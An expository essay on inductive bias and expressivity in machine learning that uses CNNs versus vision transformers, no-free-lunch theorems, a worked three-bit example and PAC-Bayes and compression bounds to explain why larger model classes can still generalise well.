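# Inductive bias and expressivity: why a less constrained model can generalise better on a task

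## What a model can represent and what it tends to learn

Expressivity is how many different functions a model can represent, and inductive bias is whatever makes a learner generalise from its training examples in one way instead of another. As intuition suggests, a model that can represent more functions often has less to guide it, so it needs more data and generalises worse. Image classification is the best-known exception.

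Until about 2020 convolutional networks (CNNs) dominated image recognition. A CNN applies the same small filter at every position of an image, so its design already contains the assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which has much less of this. A ViT cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other, near or far. How the patches lie relative to one another it has to learn from data. That looks like a handicap, yet ViTs have matched or beaten CNNs on image classification, given enough training images. (With little data the intuition holds up better: *A Comparative Study of Vision Transformers and CNNs for Few-Shot Rigid Transformation* (2025) cites earlier comparisons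 in which CNNs came out ahead of ViTs trained from scratch or on limited data.)

The size of a model class depends on which functions the architecture can represent under some setting of its parameters, whereas the usefulness of its inductive bias for a particular task depends on which of those functions training tends to find and whether they suit the task. Training can therefore find a suitable function nearly every time in a very large class, while a small class may not contain one.

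### Functions, errors and classes

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, set out the standard vocabulary using CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small images in ten categories such as cats, ships and trucks. A classifier is a function $h$ that assigns a label to every possible image, including the ones nobody has collected. A learning algorithm $A$ takes a training sample $S$ of labelled images and returns a classifier $A(S)$. Training error is the share of the sample that the classifier gets wrong:

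$$L_S(h) = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in S : h(x)\neq y\}|}{|S|}$$

What people care about is the true risk, the probability of a mistake on a fresh example from the same source $\mathcal{D}$:

$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) = \Pr\big(h(x)\neq y\big) \quad \text{for a pair } (x,y) \text{ drawn at random from } \mathcal{D}$$

Nobody knows $\mathcal{D}$, so practitioners estimate this quantity with the test error, which is the error on labelled examples kept out of training. A classifier generalises well when its error stays low on those examples too.

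A neural network architecture fixes the form of a computation and leaves the weights open. Each setting of the weights gives one function, and all the functions obtainable in this way make up the model class. The hypothesis space is the wider set of candidates within which one compares model classes, for instance every possible labelling of every possible image. (Usage varies, and many authors write "hypothesis space" for the model class itself.)

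Expressivity is the size or variety of the model class, whatever the task. Straight boundaries between two categories form a less expressive class than quadratic ones, and quadratic ones a less expressive class than polynomials of any degree. The number of parameters is a poor guide. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of the curves $\sin \alpha x$, which have a single adjustable parameter $\alpha$ and yet an infinite VC dimension. (The VC dimension, a standard measure of expressivity, is the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible combination.)

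In *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, Baxter (2000) writes that the designer must choose a hypothesis class large enough to contain a solution but small enough to generalise reliably from a reasonable number of examples. If the class contains no good function, no amount of data will help. Containing one is not sufficient, because the class may also contain an enormous number of bad functions that fit the training sample equally well, and something has to determine which function training returns.

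Tom Mitchell defined bias in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another", apart from agreement with the training examples, as quoted in Gordon and Desjardins's 1995 survey. A learner without bias in this sense would have no grounds for making predictions about examples it hasn't seen, so bias is not a defect.

Statisticians use the same word for a kind of error. Imagine training one learner on many different samples and looking at its predictions $\hat f(x)$ for a single input $x$. The expected squared error splits into three parts:

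$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\hat f(x))^2\big] = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance} + \sigma^2$$

Here bias is the gap between the average prediction and the truth, variance is the scatter of the predictions around their average, and $\sigma^2$ is noise that no learner can remove. A learner that can only fit straight lines has a very strong inductive bias, but its statistical bias is zero if the true relationship is a straight line and large if the data are curved. Social bias, the systematic disadvantage that some systems impose on groups of people, is a separate subject.

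### Why examples alone cannot settle new cases

In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) consider the task of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three attributes: hot or cold, bright or dull in colour, and reeking or not. There are $2^3 = 8$ possible bowls and $2^8 = 256$ possible ways to label them. Suppose the training sample covers six bowls: the four cold ones, all labelled not tasty, and the two hot, dull ones, both labelled tasty. The two hot, bright bowls are still unlabelled, so four of the 256 labellings agree with the sample.

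| Rule that fits all six bowls | Hot, bright, not reeking | Hot, bright, reeking |
|---|---|---|
| Tasty if hot | tasty | tasty |
| Tasty if hot and dull | not tasty | not tasty |
| Tasty if hot, unless both bright and reeking | tasty | not tasty |
| Tasty if hot and either dull or reeking | not tasty | tasty |

All four rules have zero training error. Most people would pick "tasty if hot", which reflects an inductive bias towards short rules, since nothing in the six bowls supports it over the others. The two remaining bowls can be labelled in four ways. Whichever rule an algorithm returns, it will be right about both bowls under one labelling, wrong about both under another, and right about one under the other two. Its average error over the four labellings is 1/2, the same as a coin toss.

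Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the general version, now known as a no-free-lunch theorem. If we count only errors on inputs outside the training sample, then for any two algorithms A and B there are, loosely speaking, as many target functions where A has the lower expected error as where B does. This holds even when A is cross-validation, which picks the method with the lowest error on held-out parts of the training data, and B is "anti-cross-validation", which picks the method with the highest.

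The result depends on the strong assumption that all target functions count equally. If every labelling of the unseen cases is equally likely, the labels already seen carry no information about the rest. Rao and colleagues objected in 1995 that this simply defines a universe in which learning is impossible. Wolpert answered that anyone who uses an algorithm must show that the real distribution of tasks favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must justify the uniform distribution and has not done so.

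They seem to have the stronger argument, but a weaker claim still holds and is enough here. For any algorithm that takes only data as input, there is some task on which it does badly while another algorithm does well. In a textbook version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, if the sample covers at most half of the possible inputs, every learner has some task on which its expected error exceeds 1/4, although another learner makes no errors on that task. A bias can therefore be called good or bad only for a particular task.

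Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show how fine-grained this dependence can be in *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*. They trained over 6,000 small transformers on text, code and mathematics with different activation functions (the simple nonlinear curves that a network applies between its layers). Of two standard curves, GeLU worked better for language and code, and ReLU worked better for mathematics. They then tuned the curves to individual datasets by adjusting only 128 numbers, and the tuned models learned faster or generalised better on all seven datasets. However, curves tuned on mathematics did worse than the standard ones on language and code. The models had at most 120 million parameters, so how much of the effect persists at larger scale is still unknown.

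### Ruling functions out, or making them less likely

Suppose the designer of the oatmeal classifier believes that only one attribute matters. The designer could impose a hard constraint by restricting the model class to rules that use at most one attribute. Eight of the 256 functions qualify, and three well-chosen bowls are enough to tell them apart. But if the truth is "tasty if hot and dull", the constrained learner will be wrong about the two hot, bright bowls, and it cannot fit the data even after seeing all eight bowls.

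A soft bias instead leaves all 256 functions available, and the algorithm returns a one-attribute rule as long as one fits. After six bowls, it makes the same prediction as the constrained learner. If the seventh bowl contradicts that prediction, the algorithm switches to a more complicated rule.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, draws the same contrast for images. A CNN imposes a hard constraint on a fully connected network (one in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer) by removing most of the weights and forcing the remaining ones to be equal across positions. A soft version keeps all the weights but penalises the size of any weight a CNN would lack and the difference between any weights a CNN would share. The strength of the penalty determines how closely the result resembles a CNN.

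Wilson goes further and calls hard constraints unnecessary and arguably undesirable, since a modeller should want to allow for any function that could describe the data. Part of the support is a polynomial of degree $J$ with coefficients $w_j$, fitted by minimising

$$\mathcal{L}(w) = -\log p(y \mid f(x,w)) + \sum_{j} \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

The penalty rises with the degree $j$, so the fit uses high powers only when they improve it enough to outweigh the penalty. On three regression problems of different complexity, a 15th-degree polynomial with this penalty did as well as or better than both a plain quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-degree polynomial at every sample size. These are toy problems, but they show that a larger model class need not generalise worse from small samples if the bias within it is suitable.

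A large class of functions is useless, however, if nothing ranks them. In *Do Quantum Neural Networks have Simplicity Bias?*, Pointing (2024) measured inductive bias as $P(f)$, the probability that a network with random parameters, before any training, computes the function $f$. Pointing applied this measure to all 256 functions of three bits, the same 256 as in the oatmeal example. One type of quantum network could express all of them but provably had no inductive bias. Drawing at random from the functions that fit six bowls would then leave the other two to chance. A different way of encoding the inputs gave a bias towards simple functions, but the network could no longer express parity (whether the number of ones is odd). These results suggest a trade-off between bias and expressivity in these quantum networks. The trade-off is apparently not general, because Pointing describes ordinary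 deep networks as both highly expressive and strongly biased towards simple functions.

### Convolution, self-attention and symmetry

A convolutional layer holds a small grid of weights, say three by three, called a filter. It places the filter over one spot of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight above it, adds up the products, and repeats this at every position. The output is a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. The layer is restricted in two ways, since each output depends only on a small neighbourhood (locality) and the same filter is used at every position (weight sharing).

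Together they give the layer a symmetry called translation equivariance, which means that if the image shifts, the output map shifts with it. In general, a function $f$ is equivariant to a transformation $T$ when $f(Tx) = T'f(x)$, where $T'$ is the corresponding transformation of the output, and invariant when $f(Tx) = f(x)$. A program that marks the outline of a cat should be equivariant to shifts, while one that only outputs the label "cat" should be invariant to them.

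Self-attention, the central operation of a ViT, works on a list of patches. Cutting an image of 224 by 224 pixels into squares of 16 by 16 gives 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector and computes a weight for every pair of patches based on their contents. Each patch then receives a weighted mixture of information from all the patches, so a single layer can combine information from across the whole image, and the weights vary from image to image. A learned vector added to each patch marks its position, but Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that at the start of training these vectors carry no information about the two-dimensional layout.

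### Where else bias comes from

Architecture is the most visible source of inductive bias, and comparisons of CNNs with ViTs tend to focus on it. The rest of the training procedure also biases what a model learns.

Initialisation, the choice of starting weights, can influence what a model tends to learn without changing what it can represent. *Structured Initialization for Attention in Vision Transformers* (2024) sets up a ViT so that its attention maps at first resemble random convolution filters. The ViT can still represent every function it could before, but training starts from a CNN-like state, and this improved ViTs trained on small datasets. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) cautions that training may not preserve structure of this kind, so the influence may fade.

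The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights step by step, matters most when many functions fit the training data perfectly. In linear regression with at least as many features as examples, stochastic gradient descent (which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error on a few examples) provably finds the perfect fit with the smallest weights, as Sterkenburg and colleagues recount. In *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) started small networks from identical weights and trained them on three versions of a handwritten-digit task in sequence. Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how the weights interact, produced a more compact internal representation and less forgetting of the earlier versions than two common alternatives did. Pascanu and colleagues say that the optimiser changes a model's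 "effective expressivity", the functions that training can reach, without changing the model class.

Test scores don't always reveal differences between the functions that models learn. On financial time series, *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) found that different optimisers selected different functions even when their test losses were statistically indistinguishable. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, also affects which function is learned. *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) notes that large steps can avoid solutions in sharply curved regions of the loss.

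Regularisation means discouraging some solutions, for example by adding a term to the training objective, as Wilson's penalty on high powers does. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) lists it as a typical way to implement a soft bias and notes that most modern training recipes combine several soft biases.

Pretraining, which means training on a large general dataset before adapting the model to the task of interest, provides starting weights that act as a bias on the new task. Baxter analysed a closely related theoretical setting, in which a learner uses $n$ related tasks to find features that suit them all. Each task then needs on the order of $a + b/n$ examples, where $a$ is the number that would suffice if the right features were known in advance and $b$ measures the complexity of the possible feature sets. The examples needed to find the features, which serve as the bias, are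 divided among the tasks, so each task needs fewer as $n$ grows.

Data augmentation, which means training on transformed copies of the examples, introduces a bias in Mitchell's sense because it assumes that the transformations leave the label unchanged. A rotated copy of a photograph, for example, is not a new observation, and whoever adds it with the same label is assuming that rotation doesn't affect the label. Augmentation still fits the definition of inductive bias a little awkwardly, because it "changes the data distribution rather than the model", as *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) puts it.

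Data augmentation does not guarantee equivariance. *Data Augmentation and Regularization for Learning Group Equivariance* (2025) points out that a network with equivariance built into its design is exactly equivariant throughout training, whereas a network trained on augmented data has to learn it. However, *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks* (2025) found that, for linear networks trained on squared error, augmentation and a hard-wired constraint led to the same optimum, although in its experiment augmentation used four times as many samples and about four times as many parameters.

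## How a large set of functions can still favour the right ones

Architecture, starting weights, optimiser and augmentation all push a learner towards some functions and away from others. Their joint effect can be described by a probability distribution over functions, assigned before looking at any training labels. Pointing's $P(f)$, measured on networks with random parameters, is one such distribution. The functions with a probability above zero make up the model class, which determines expressivity, and the way the probability is spread over them is the bias. A hard constraint sets some of the probabilities to zero, and a soft bias makes them unequal.

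The division comes from Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, who call the two parts the support and the inductive biases of a model. They define both through the marginal likelihood,

$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid\mathcal{M}) = \int p(\mathcal{D}\mid\mathcal{M},w)\,p(w)\,dw$$

which is the probability of getting the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ if one draws the weights $w$ of model $\mathcal{M}$ at random and lets the resulting function produce the labels. The support is every dataset for which this number is above zero.

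Since the probabilities add up to one, a model can only make some datasets likelier by making others less likely. A linear model bets heavily on a few datasets and gives most others nothing. A very large fully connected network might give almost every dataset some probability, but so evenly that no realistic set of images gets much. A CNN also covers a great deal, and concentrates on data that look like images. (The three are a sketch, and Wilson and Izmailov did not measure them.)

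Wilson and Izmailov advise making the support as large as possible and concentrating on how probability is spread over it. To model a series of monthly airline passenger numbers, they would choose a polynomial of order 10,000 over a straight line or a cubic, because some setting of its coefficients describes the data better than any line or cubic. Most audiences offered the same options choose the line or the cubic for fear of overfitting. The order-10,000 polynomial is a sensible choice only if its coefficients are given suitable probabilities.

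### Two learners on eight inputs

The oatmeal example had eight possible bowls and 256 ways to label them. We can write each bowl as a string of three bits, from 000 to 111. Each labelling is then a function of three bits, and 256 functions are few enough to work through by hand.

Class A contains the functions whose output depends only on the number of ones in the input. There are four possible counts, so the class has $2^4 = 16$ functions, and each gets probability 1/16. This is a hard constraint, equivalent to assuming that the order of the bits never matters.

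Class B contains all 256 functions. Half of its probability is split equally among eight simple ones: the two constants, the three functions that copy a single bit and the three that negate a single bit. Each of these gets 1/16. The other 248 functions share the remaining half equally and get 1/496 each. Both learners discard every function that disagrees with any example they see, then rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

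Suppose the target function returns the first bit of the input, and the training data are 100→1, 010→0, 110→1 and 001→0. No function in A fits these data. The inputs 100 and 010 each contain a single 1, so every function in A gives them the same label, but their correct labels differ, so adding more data will not help.

In B, 16 functions fit, because the four unseen inputs can take labels in $2^4$ ways. One of them is "first bit", with probability 1/16, or 31/496. The other 15 have 1/496 each. After rescaling, the target has

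$$\frac{31}{31+15} = 67\%$$

of the probability. Since $-\log_2 0.67 = 0.57$, B is 0.57 bits short of certainty. Had all 256 functions started out equal, the target would have 1/16 of the probability, which is 4 bits short, and every unseen input would still be a coin toss. This is the no-free-lunch result again, which *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) derives by the same kind of counting.

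Now let the target be "majority", which outputs 1 when at least two bits are 1, with the data 000→0, 100→0, 110→1 and 111→1. These inputs cover all four possible counts of 1s, so only the right function in A fits. In B, 16 functions fit again, but the simple one is "second bit", which gets 67% of the probability and is wrong on two of the four unseen inputs, 010 and 101. Majority gets 1/46, which is about 5.5 bits short of certainty and lower than the 1/16 it would get if the 16 functions were equally likely.

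With more data, B does learn majority, but slowly. An example with input 010 or 101 eliminates "second bit". After that, no simple function fits, the eight remaining functions are equally likely, and B has to learn the rest of majority one input at a time.

| Spread of probability | Target "first bit" | Target "majority" |
|---|---|---|
| Class A: equal over the 16 counting functions | cannot fit | 0 bits short |
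| All 256 functions, equal | 4 bits short | 4 bits short |
| Class B: half on the eight simple functions | 0.57 bits short | 5.5 bits short |
| All 256 functions, half on the 16 counting functions | 4 bits short | 1 bit short |

The last row is a softened version of A. On majority it gives up one bit compared with the hard constraint. On "first bit" it does no better than an equal spread, but it can at least fit the data, and it will get there once it has seen every input. (Residual pathway priors, which Wilson cites, soften symmetry constraints in real networks.)

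The two classes that contain all 256 functions and have a preference among them are equally expressive, but they do well on different targets. Class A is much less expressive than either, and it is the best of the four classes on one target but useless on the other.

### What a function costs

The example shows that a large class can generalise well. A theorem shows how well, for any class whose functions one could number off in a list. Choose probabilities $P(h)$ before seeing the data. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $n$ independent training examples, every function $h$ satisfies

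$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) \le L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

where $L_S$ is the training error and $L_{\mathcal{D}}$ the true risk, as before. This is the countable-hypothesis bound, also called the Occam's razor bound. The size of the class appears nowhere in it.

For a single function chosen before seeing the data, the training error is an average over $n$ independent examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the true risk exceeds the training error by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. But a learner chooses its function after seeing the data, so the proof needs a bound that holds for all functions at once.

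Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, treats $\delta$ as a "confidence budget", the total probability of being misled that one is willing to accept. Each function $h$ receives a share $P(h)\delta$. Setting $e^{-2nt^2} = P(h)\delta$ and solving for $t$ gives the square root in the bound. The shares add up to at most $\delta$, so the probability that at least one function breaks its limit is also at most $\delta$. One has to divide $\delta$ before seeing the data, because Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to a limit that depends on the sample.

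With 100 examples and 95% confidence, a function in class A, at 1/16, can have a true risk at most 17 percentage points above its training error. "First bit" in class B also has probability 1/16, so its limit is the same 17 points, although B is sixteen times larger. With an equal spread over all 256 functions the limit would be 20.7 points. For the functions that B does not favour, it is 21.5. (A hundred random draws would in fact reveal nearly all eight inputs, so these guarantees are very loose. The differences between them are what matters.)

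The favourites therefore gain almost four points, while all other functions lose less than one. In general, if half the probability is reserved for favourites, no other function loses more than one bit compared with an equal spread. By this bound, then, a soft bias does little harm even when the right function is not a favourite.

This works because at most 16 functions can have a probability of 1/16 or more, however large the class is, so there are few chances for a wrong favourite to fit the examples by luck. For example, "second bit" disagrees with majority on two of the eight inputs. If inputs are equally likely, four random examples miss both 32% of the time, but twenty miss both only 0.3% of the time. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) makes the same point about neural networks, where a distribution skewed towards simple functions serves the same purpose as a small finite class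 in the older theory.

A more realistic training set has 50,000 examples, as CIFAR-10's does. We can write $P(h)$ as $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the number of bits an ideal code based on $P$ needs to specify $h$. If $h$ takes 1,000 bits, the bound on its error on new data is about 8 percentage points above its training error. The gap rises to 26 points at 10,000 bits and 83 at 100,000. Beyond about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

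PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend the idea to a learner that returns a distribution $Q$ over functions and draws one at random for each prediction. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, start from McAllester's version:

$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\big[L_{\mathcal{D}}(h)\big] \le \mathbb{E}_{h\sim Q}\big[L_S(h)\big] + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\ln(n/\delta)+2}{2n-1}}$$

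The term $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the learner has moved from $P$ in response to the data. If $Q$ puts all its probability on one function $h$, the term reduces to $\ln 1/P(h)$. If $Q$ is spread over several functions that fit the data, the term is smaller. In class B, it is 4 bits when $Q$ contains only "first bit" and 3.4 bits when $Q$ keeps all 16 fitting functions at their rescaled probabilities.

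That second figure is also the negative logarithm of the marginal likelihood. For the "first bit" data, the marginal likelihood under B is 46/496, or 9.3%. For the majority data, it is also 9.3% under B but only 6.3% under A. Someone who used marginal likelihood to choose between the two learners would therefore pick B for majority and get half the unseen inputs wrong. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because with four examples it guarantees almost nothing.

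### Charging for the whole class

Two older and better-known measures work differently. The VC dimension, the number of points that a class can label at will, is 4 for class A and 8 for class B. It leads to a bound of the form

$$L_{\mathcal{D}}(h) \le L_S(h) + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}}\right)$$

with $d$ for the VC dimension. The same penalty applies to every function in the class, and it stays the same however B spreads its probability.

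The VC approach has the advantage of covering classes too large to list. As Seldin explains, we can use a sample to tell functions apart only if they label its points differently, and the number of different labellings is finite. Straight lines through the origin of a plane can split two points in all four ways, but three points in at most six of the eight. A guarantee becomes possible once the number of labellings stops doubling with each new point. If it never stops, there is no guarantee, because the class can fit any labels.

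Rademacher complexity measures the ability to fit noise directly. Flip a coin for each training input to get a random label $\sigma_i$ of $+1$ or $-1$, find the function in the class that agrees best with the coins, and average over many rounds of flips:

$$\text{Rademacher complexity} = \text{average over } \sigma \text{ of } \; \max_{h} \; \frac{\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)}{n}$$

A class scores 1 if it can match any labels assigned by coin flips. Class B can do this on the inputs 100, 010, 110 and 001, but class A scores 0.625 because it must give the same label to the three inputs with a single 1. The corresponding bound adds twice the score to the training error, so a score near 1 makes the bound useless.

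Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, in effect carried out this test on real networks. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, so a ship might be labelled "frog", and trained standard networks on these labels without changing any settings. The table compares three networks trained without data augmentation or a penalty on large weights, all of which fitted the true training labels perfectly.

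| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (a CNN) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet (a CNN) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Guessing among ten categories gives 10% accuracy. The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and doing so increased training time by only a small constant factor. They also memorised labels for images of random pixels. On ImageNet, a far larger collection with 1,000 categories, a full-sized Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on more than a million random labels.

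Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with $2n+d$ parameters can produce any labelling of $n$ examples with $d$ input values each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so about 103,000 parameters are enough. This is a small fraction of the number in the networks in the table.

Inception's gap between training and test accuracy grew from 14 points to 90 between the two runs, even though the architecture, number of parameters and optimiser were the same. No measure that depends only on the class of functions can explain the difference, and the Rademacher complexity of these networks must be close to 1.

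Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that we can't explain generalisation by assuming that training only reaches a small, simple part of the nominal class. If it did, training error would be a good guide to true risk. True risk is high on random labels, so training error would have to be high too, but it was almost zero.

Explicit regularisation does not make the older account correct either. Random cropping of the images and a penalty on large weights together raised Inception's accuracy from 85.75% to 89.05%, a useful gain but too small to explain the difference between learning and memorising.

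All three networks in the table can fit noise, so by that test they are about equally expressive, yet their accuracy on true labels ranges from 52% to 86%. The fully connected network has the most parameters and the lowest accuracy. The accuracies differ because many functions fit the training data, and each network tends to find different ones.

Wilson and Izmailov argued that this behaviour is not unique to neural networks. They repeated the experiment with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that assigns probabilities to functions and in this case favours smooth ones. With random CIFAR-10 labels, it reached 100% training accuracy and 10.4% test accuracy. With the true labels, it reached 54.3% test accuracy, so it can also fit noise and still generalise when the labels are real.

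The match is not perfect, since the Gaussian process fitted only 72.8% of the training set with true labels, while the networks fitted all of it. The particular bias also matters a lot, because a bias towards smooth functions beats guessing by a wide margin, but Inception's bias suits photographs far better.

### A polynomial that can fit anything

Wilson later reduced the argument to a polynomial with coefficients $w_j$ and penalty $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$. With $\gamma = 2$, a coefficient of 0.1 adds 0.02 to the training objective if it multiplies $x$, and about 328 if it multiplies $x^{15}$. When the data lie on a straight line, a high-order polynomial can fit them perfectly with countless different coefficients, but the penalty favours the line.

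In probabilistic terms, the penalty corresponds to a bell curve for each coefficient, centred on zero and narrower for higher powers. With $\gamma = 2$, the standard deviation is 0.5 for the coefficient of $x$ and 0.004 for that of $x^{15}$. Every coefficient value remains possible, so the model class still includes every polynomial of that order.

In Wilson's tests, the penalised polynomial could match or beat both the plain quadratic and the unpenalised 15th-order polynomial because those two fail in different circumstances. The quadratic needs little data but cannot fit a complicated curve however much data it gets, while the unpenalised 15th-order polynomial can fit the curve but needs a large sample to estimate its 16 coefficients accurately.

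A 150th-order version of the penalised polynomial fitted both simple and complicated structured data reasonably well, and it also passed through every point of a purely random dataset. Wilson argues that if the random-label experiment calls for a new theory of generalisation, then this polynomial does too.

On this account, the textbook advice to choose a polynomial of intermediate order has the same cause. In a well-known example from Bishop's 2006 textbook, comparing polynomials by marginal likelihood favours an intermediate order. Wilson attributes this to using equally wide bell curves for all the coefficients, which makes high-order polynomials very wiggly by default. With curves that narrow as the order rises, the comparison could favour an arbitrarily high order.

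However, the tests against the two plain polynomials give little support to Wilson's stronger claim that hard constraints are unnecessary. The penalty assumes that low powers matter most, which evidently suited the three test problems. It would suit a relationship made up of $x^{15}$ alone badly, just as class B suited majority badly, and a learner restricted to the right power would need far less data.

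### From the bound to real networks

To apply the bound to a trained network, researchers usually choose a $P$ that gives more probability to functions with shorter descriptions, $P(h) \propto 2^{-K(h)}$, where the Kolmogorov complexity $K(h)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $h$. $K(h)$ is not computable in general, but the size of any compressed file that reproduces the network gives an upper limit. Researchers can therefore train a network, compress it, and put the file size and the training error into the formula.

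*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that such a bound depends only on the function's prior probability and its performance on the data, so it does not matter how training found the function. The bound also applies when the weights are continuous numbers, because a computer stores them with finite precision.

Compression is essential. If every setting of Inception's 1.6 million weights were equally likely, at 32 bits per weight, describing one setting would take 53 million bits. The penalty would then be about 19, and any penalty above 1 is meaningless.

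Lotfi and colleagues shortened the description by restricting training to a random low-dimensional slice of the weight space and rounding the result to a few learned values. Wilson cites their guarantee that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. But that figure relies on a $P$ they had already trained on part of the data. With a $P$ chosen without any data, the guaranteed maximum error was 58.2%, compared with an error of 90% for random guessing.

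Lotfi and colleagues found that testing the pretrained $P$ on the rest of the training data gave a guarantee about as good as their stronger guarantee, which therefore adds little to an ordinary held-out test. They consider the weaker guarantee more informative, and it did depend on structure in the data. When they shuffled the pixels, networks became harder to compress and the guarantee got worse.

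Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, found much shorter descriptions of language models by encoding the training process instead of the weights. A student model samples candidate training examples from its own predictions, and a teacher model trained on real data selects which ones the student is trained on. The code records only these selections, so its length does not depend on the number of parameters. The selections take few bits where the two models' predictions are already similar.

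At equal performance, larger models took fewer bits to describe. When Qiu and colleagues increased model size and training data together, the generalisation guarantee became tighter, and it held up for models with a billion parameters. The guarantee applies to the student, not the teacher, and part of the advantage of larger models comes from the extra computation used to decode them. Even so, these results are the opposite of what a penalty on class size would predict.

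A tight generalisation bound may still be a poor explanation. *Position* (2025), an audit of generalisation measures, found that the KL term in the compression bounds of Lotfi and colleagues stayed almost flat as the training set grew, although a good measure should reflect how the problem changes with more data. It also objects that these bounds allow a sizeable training error in the compressed network, when the original has almost none. The bounds may therefore reflect the quality of the compression more than the reason the original network generalises.

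### What the choice of probabilities leaves unexplained

The bound holds for any $P$ fixed in advance, though a bad choice makes it loose. $P$ only divides the allowed probability of failure among the functions, so it need not match the network's own bias. The theorem therefore cannot show that a network is biased towards simple functions, or that simple functions suit the task.

This is the main objection of Sterkenburg and colleagues. The classical theorems connect the size of a class with generalisation, whatever functions the class contains. The group knows of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function. PAC-Bayes bounds are not comparable, because they are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to be probable under $P$, which is an assumption about the task. Calling the preference for simple functions "Occam's razor" therefore makes it sound better justified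 than it is.

The counting argument supports them. "First bit" had its guarantee in class B because it was one of the few functions with a large share, not because it was simple. If the eight large shares in B had gone to complicated functions, those functions would have had the same guarantee.

How simple a function is also depends on the language used to describe it. In a programming language with a built-in command for counting ones, majority is a short program and "second bit" may be a longer one. Wilson answers that translating between languages requires only a compiler, which is typically some kilobytes at most and so negligible next to datasets that can run to terabytes.

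That is a fair reply for the largest models, but not for CIFAR-10, because the bound depends on the number of examples, not their size in bytes. With 50,000 examples, the total allowance is 18 kilobytes, and an extra 2 kilobytes would by themselves account for 33 percentage points.

The narrower claim still holds, and it is enough to answer the intuition that a larger class must generalise worse. Once a learner has found a function that fits a large sample and had a high prior probability, the guarantee requires only that new examples come from the same source as the old ones, not that the world is simple. Why such functions exist for photographs or text, and why training finds them, remain open questions. Sterkenburg makes the general point in *Solomonoff induction* (2026) that a Bayesian analysis shows that the assumption is in the prior but does not justify the prior. Wilson fills the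 gap with the empirical claim that neural networks and real-world data both tend towards short descriptions.

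## Measuring inductive bias in bits

When all 256 functions of three bits started out equal, four examples left the target 4 bits short of certainty. Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty*, extend this kind of shortfall to real tasks such as image classification. They call it inductive bias complexity:

$$\tilde I = -\log_2 P\big(\text{test error} \le \varepsilon \;\big|\; \text{training data fitted}\big)$$

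Every function in the hypothesis space is equally likely to be drawn, and the condition after the vertical bar limits the draw to those that fit the training data. The probability is the share of these functions whose test error is at most $\varepsilon$. Whoever measures the inductive bias has to choose $\varepsilon$, and Boopathy and colleagues choose 10% for ImageNet.

The logarithm turns the share into bits. If half of the fitting functions generalise, the task needs 1 bit of inductive bias, and if one in 1,024 does, it needs 10. Each bit halves the set of candidates left by the training data. Tolerating some errors reduces the number of bits needed. In the three-bit case, accepting up to one wrong answer among the eight inputs would admit 5 of the 16 fitting functions instead of 1, and the inductive bias needed would fall from 4 bits to 1.7.

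### A quantity that belongs to the task

The formula has no term for the model. The hypothesis space is supposed to contain every model class that anyone might reasonably use, including CNNs and ViTs. Once we fix this space, the training set and $\varepsilon$, the number is the same whichever architecture we choose.

Sample complexity measures how many examples a learner needs with a given model class, whereas inductive bias complexity measures how much information the learner needs beyond a given set of examples. Expressivity is also a property of a model class, and we can work it out without specifying a task.

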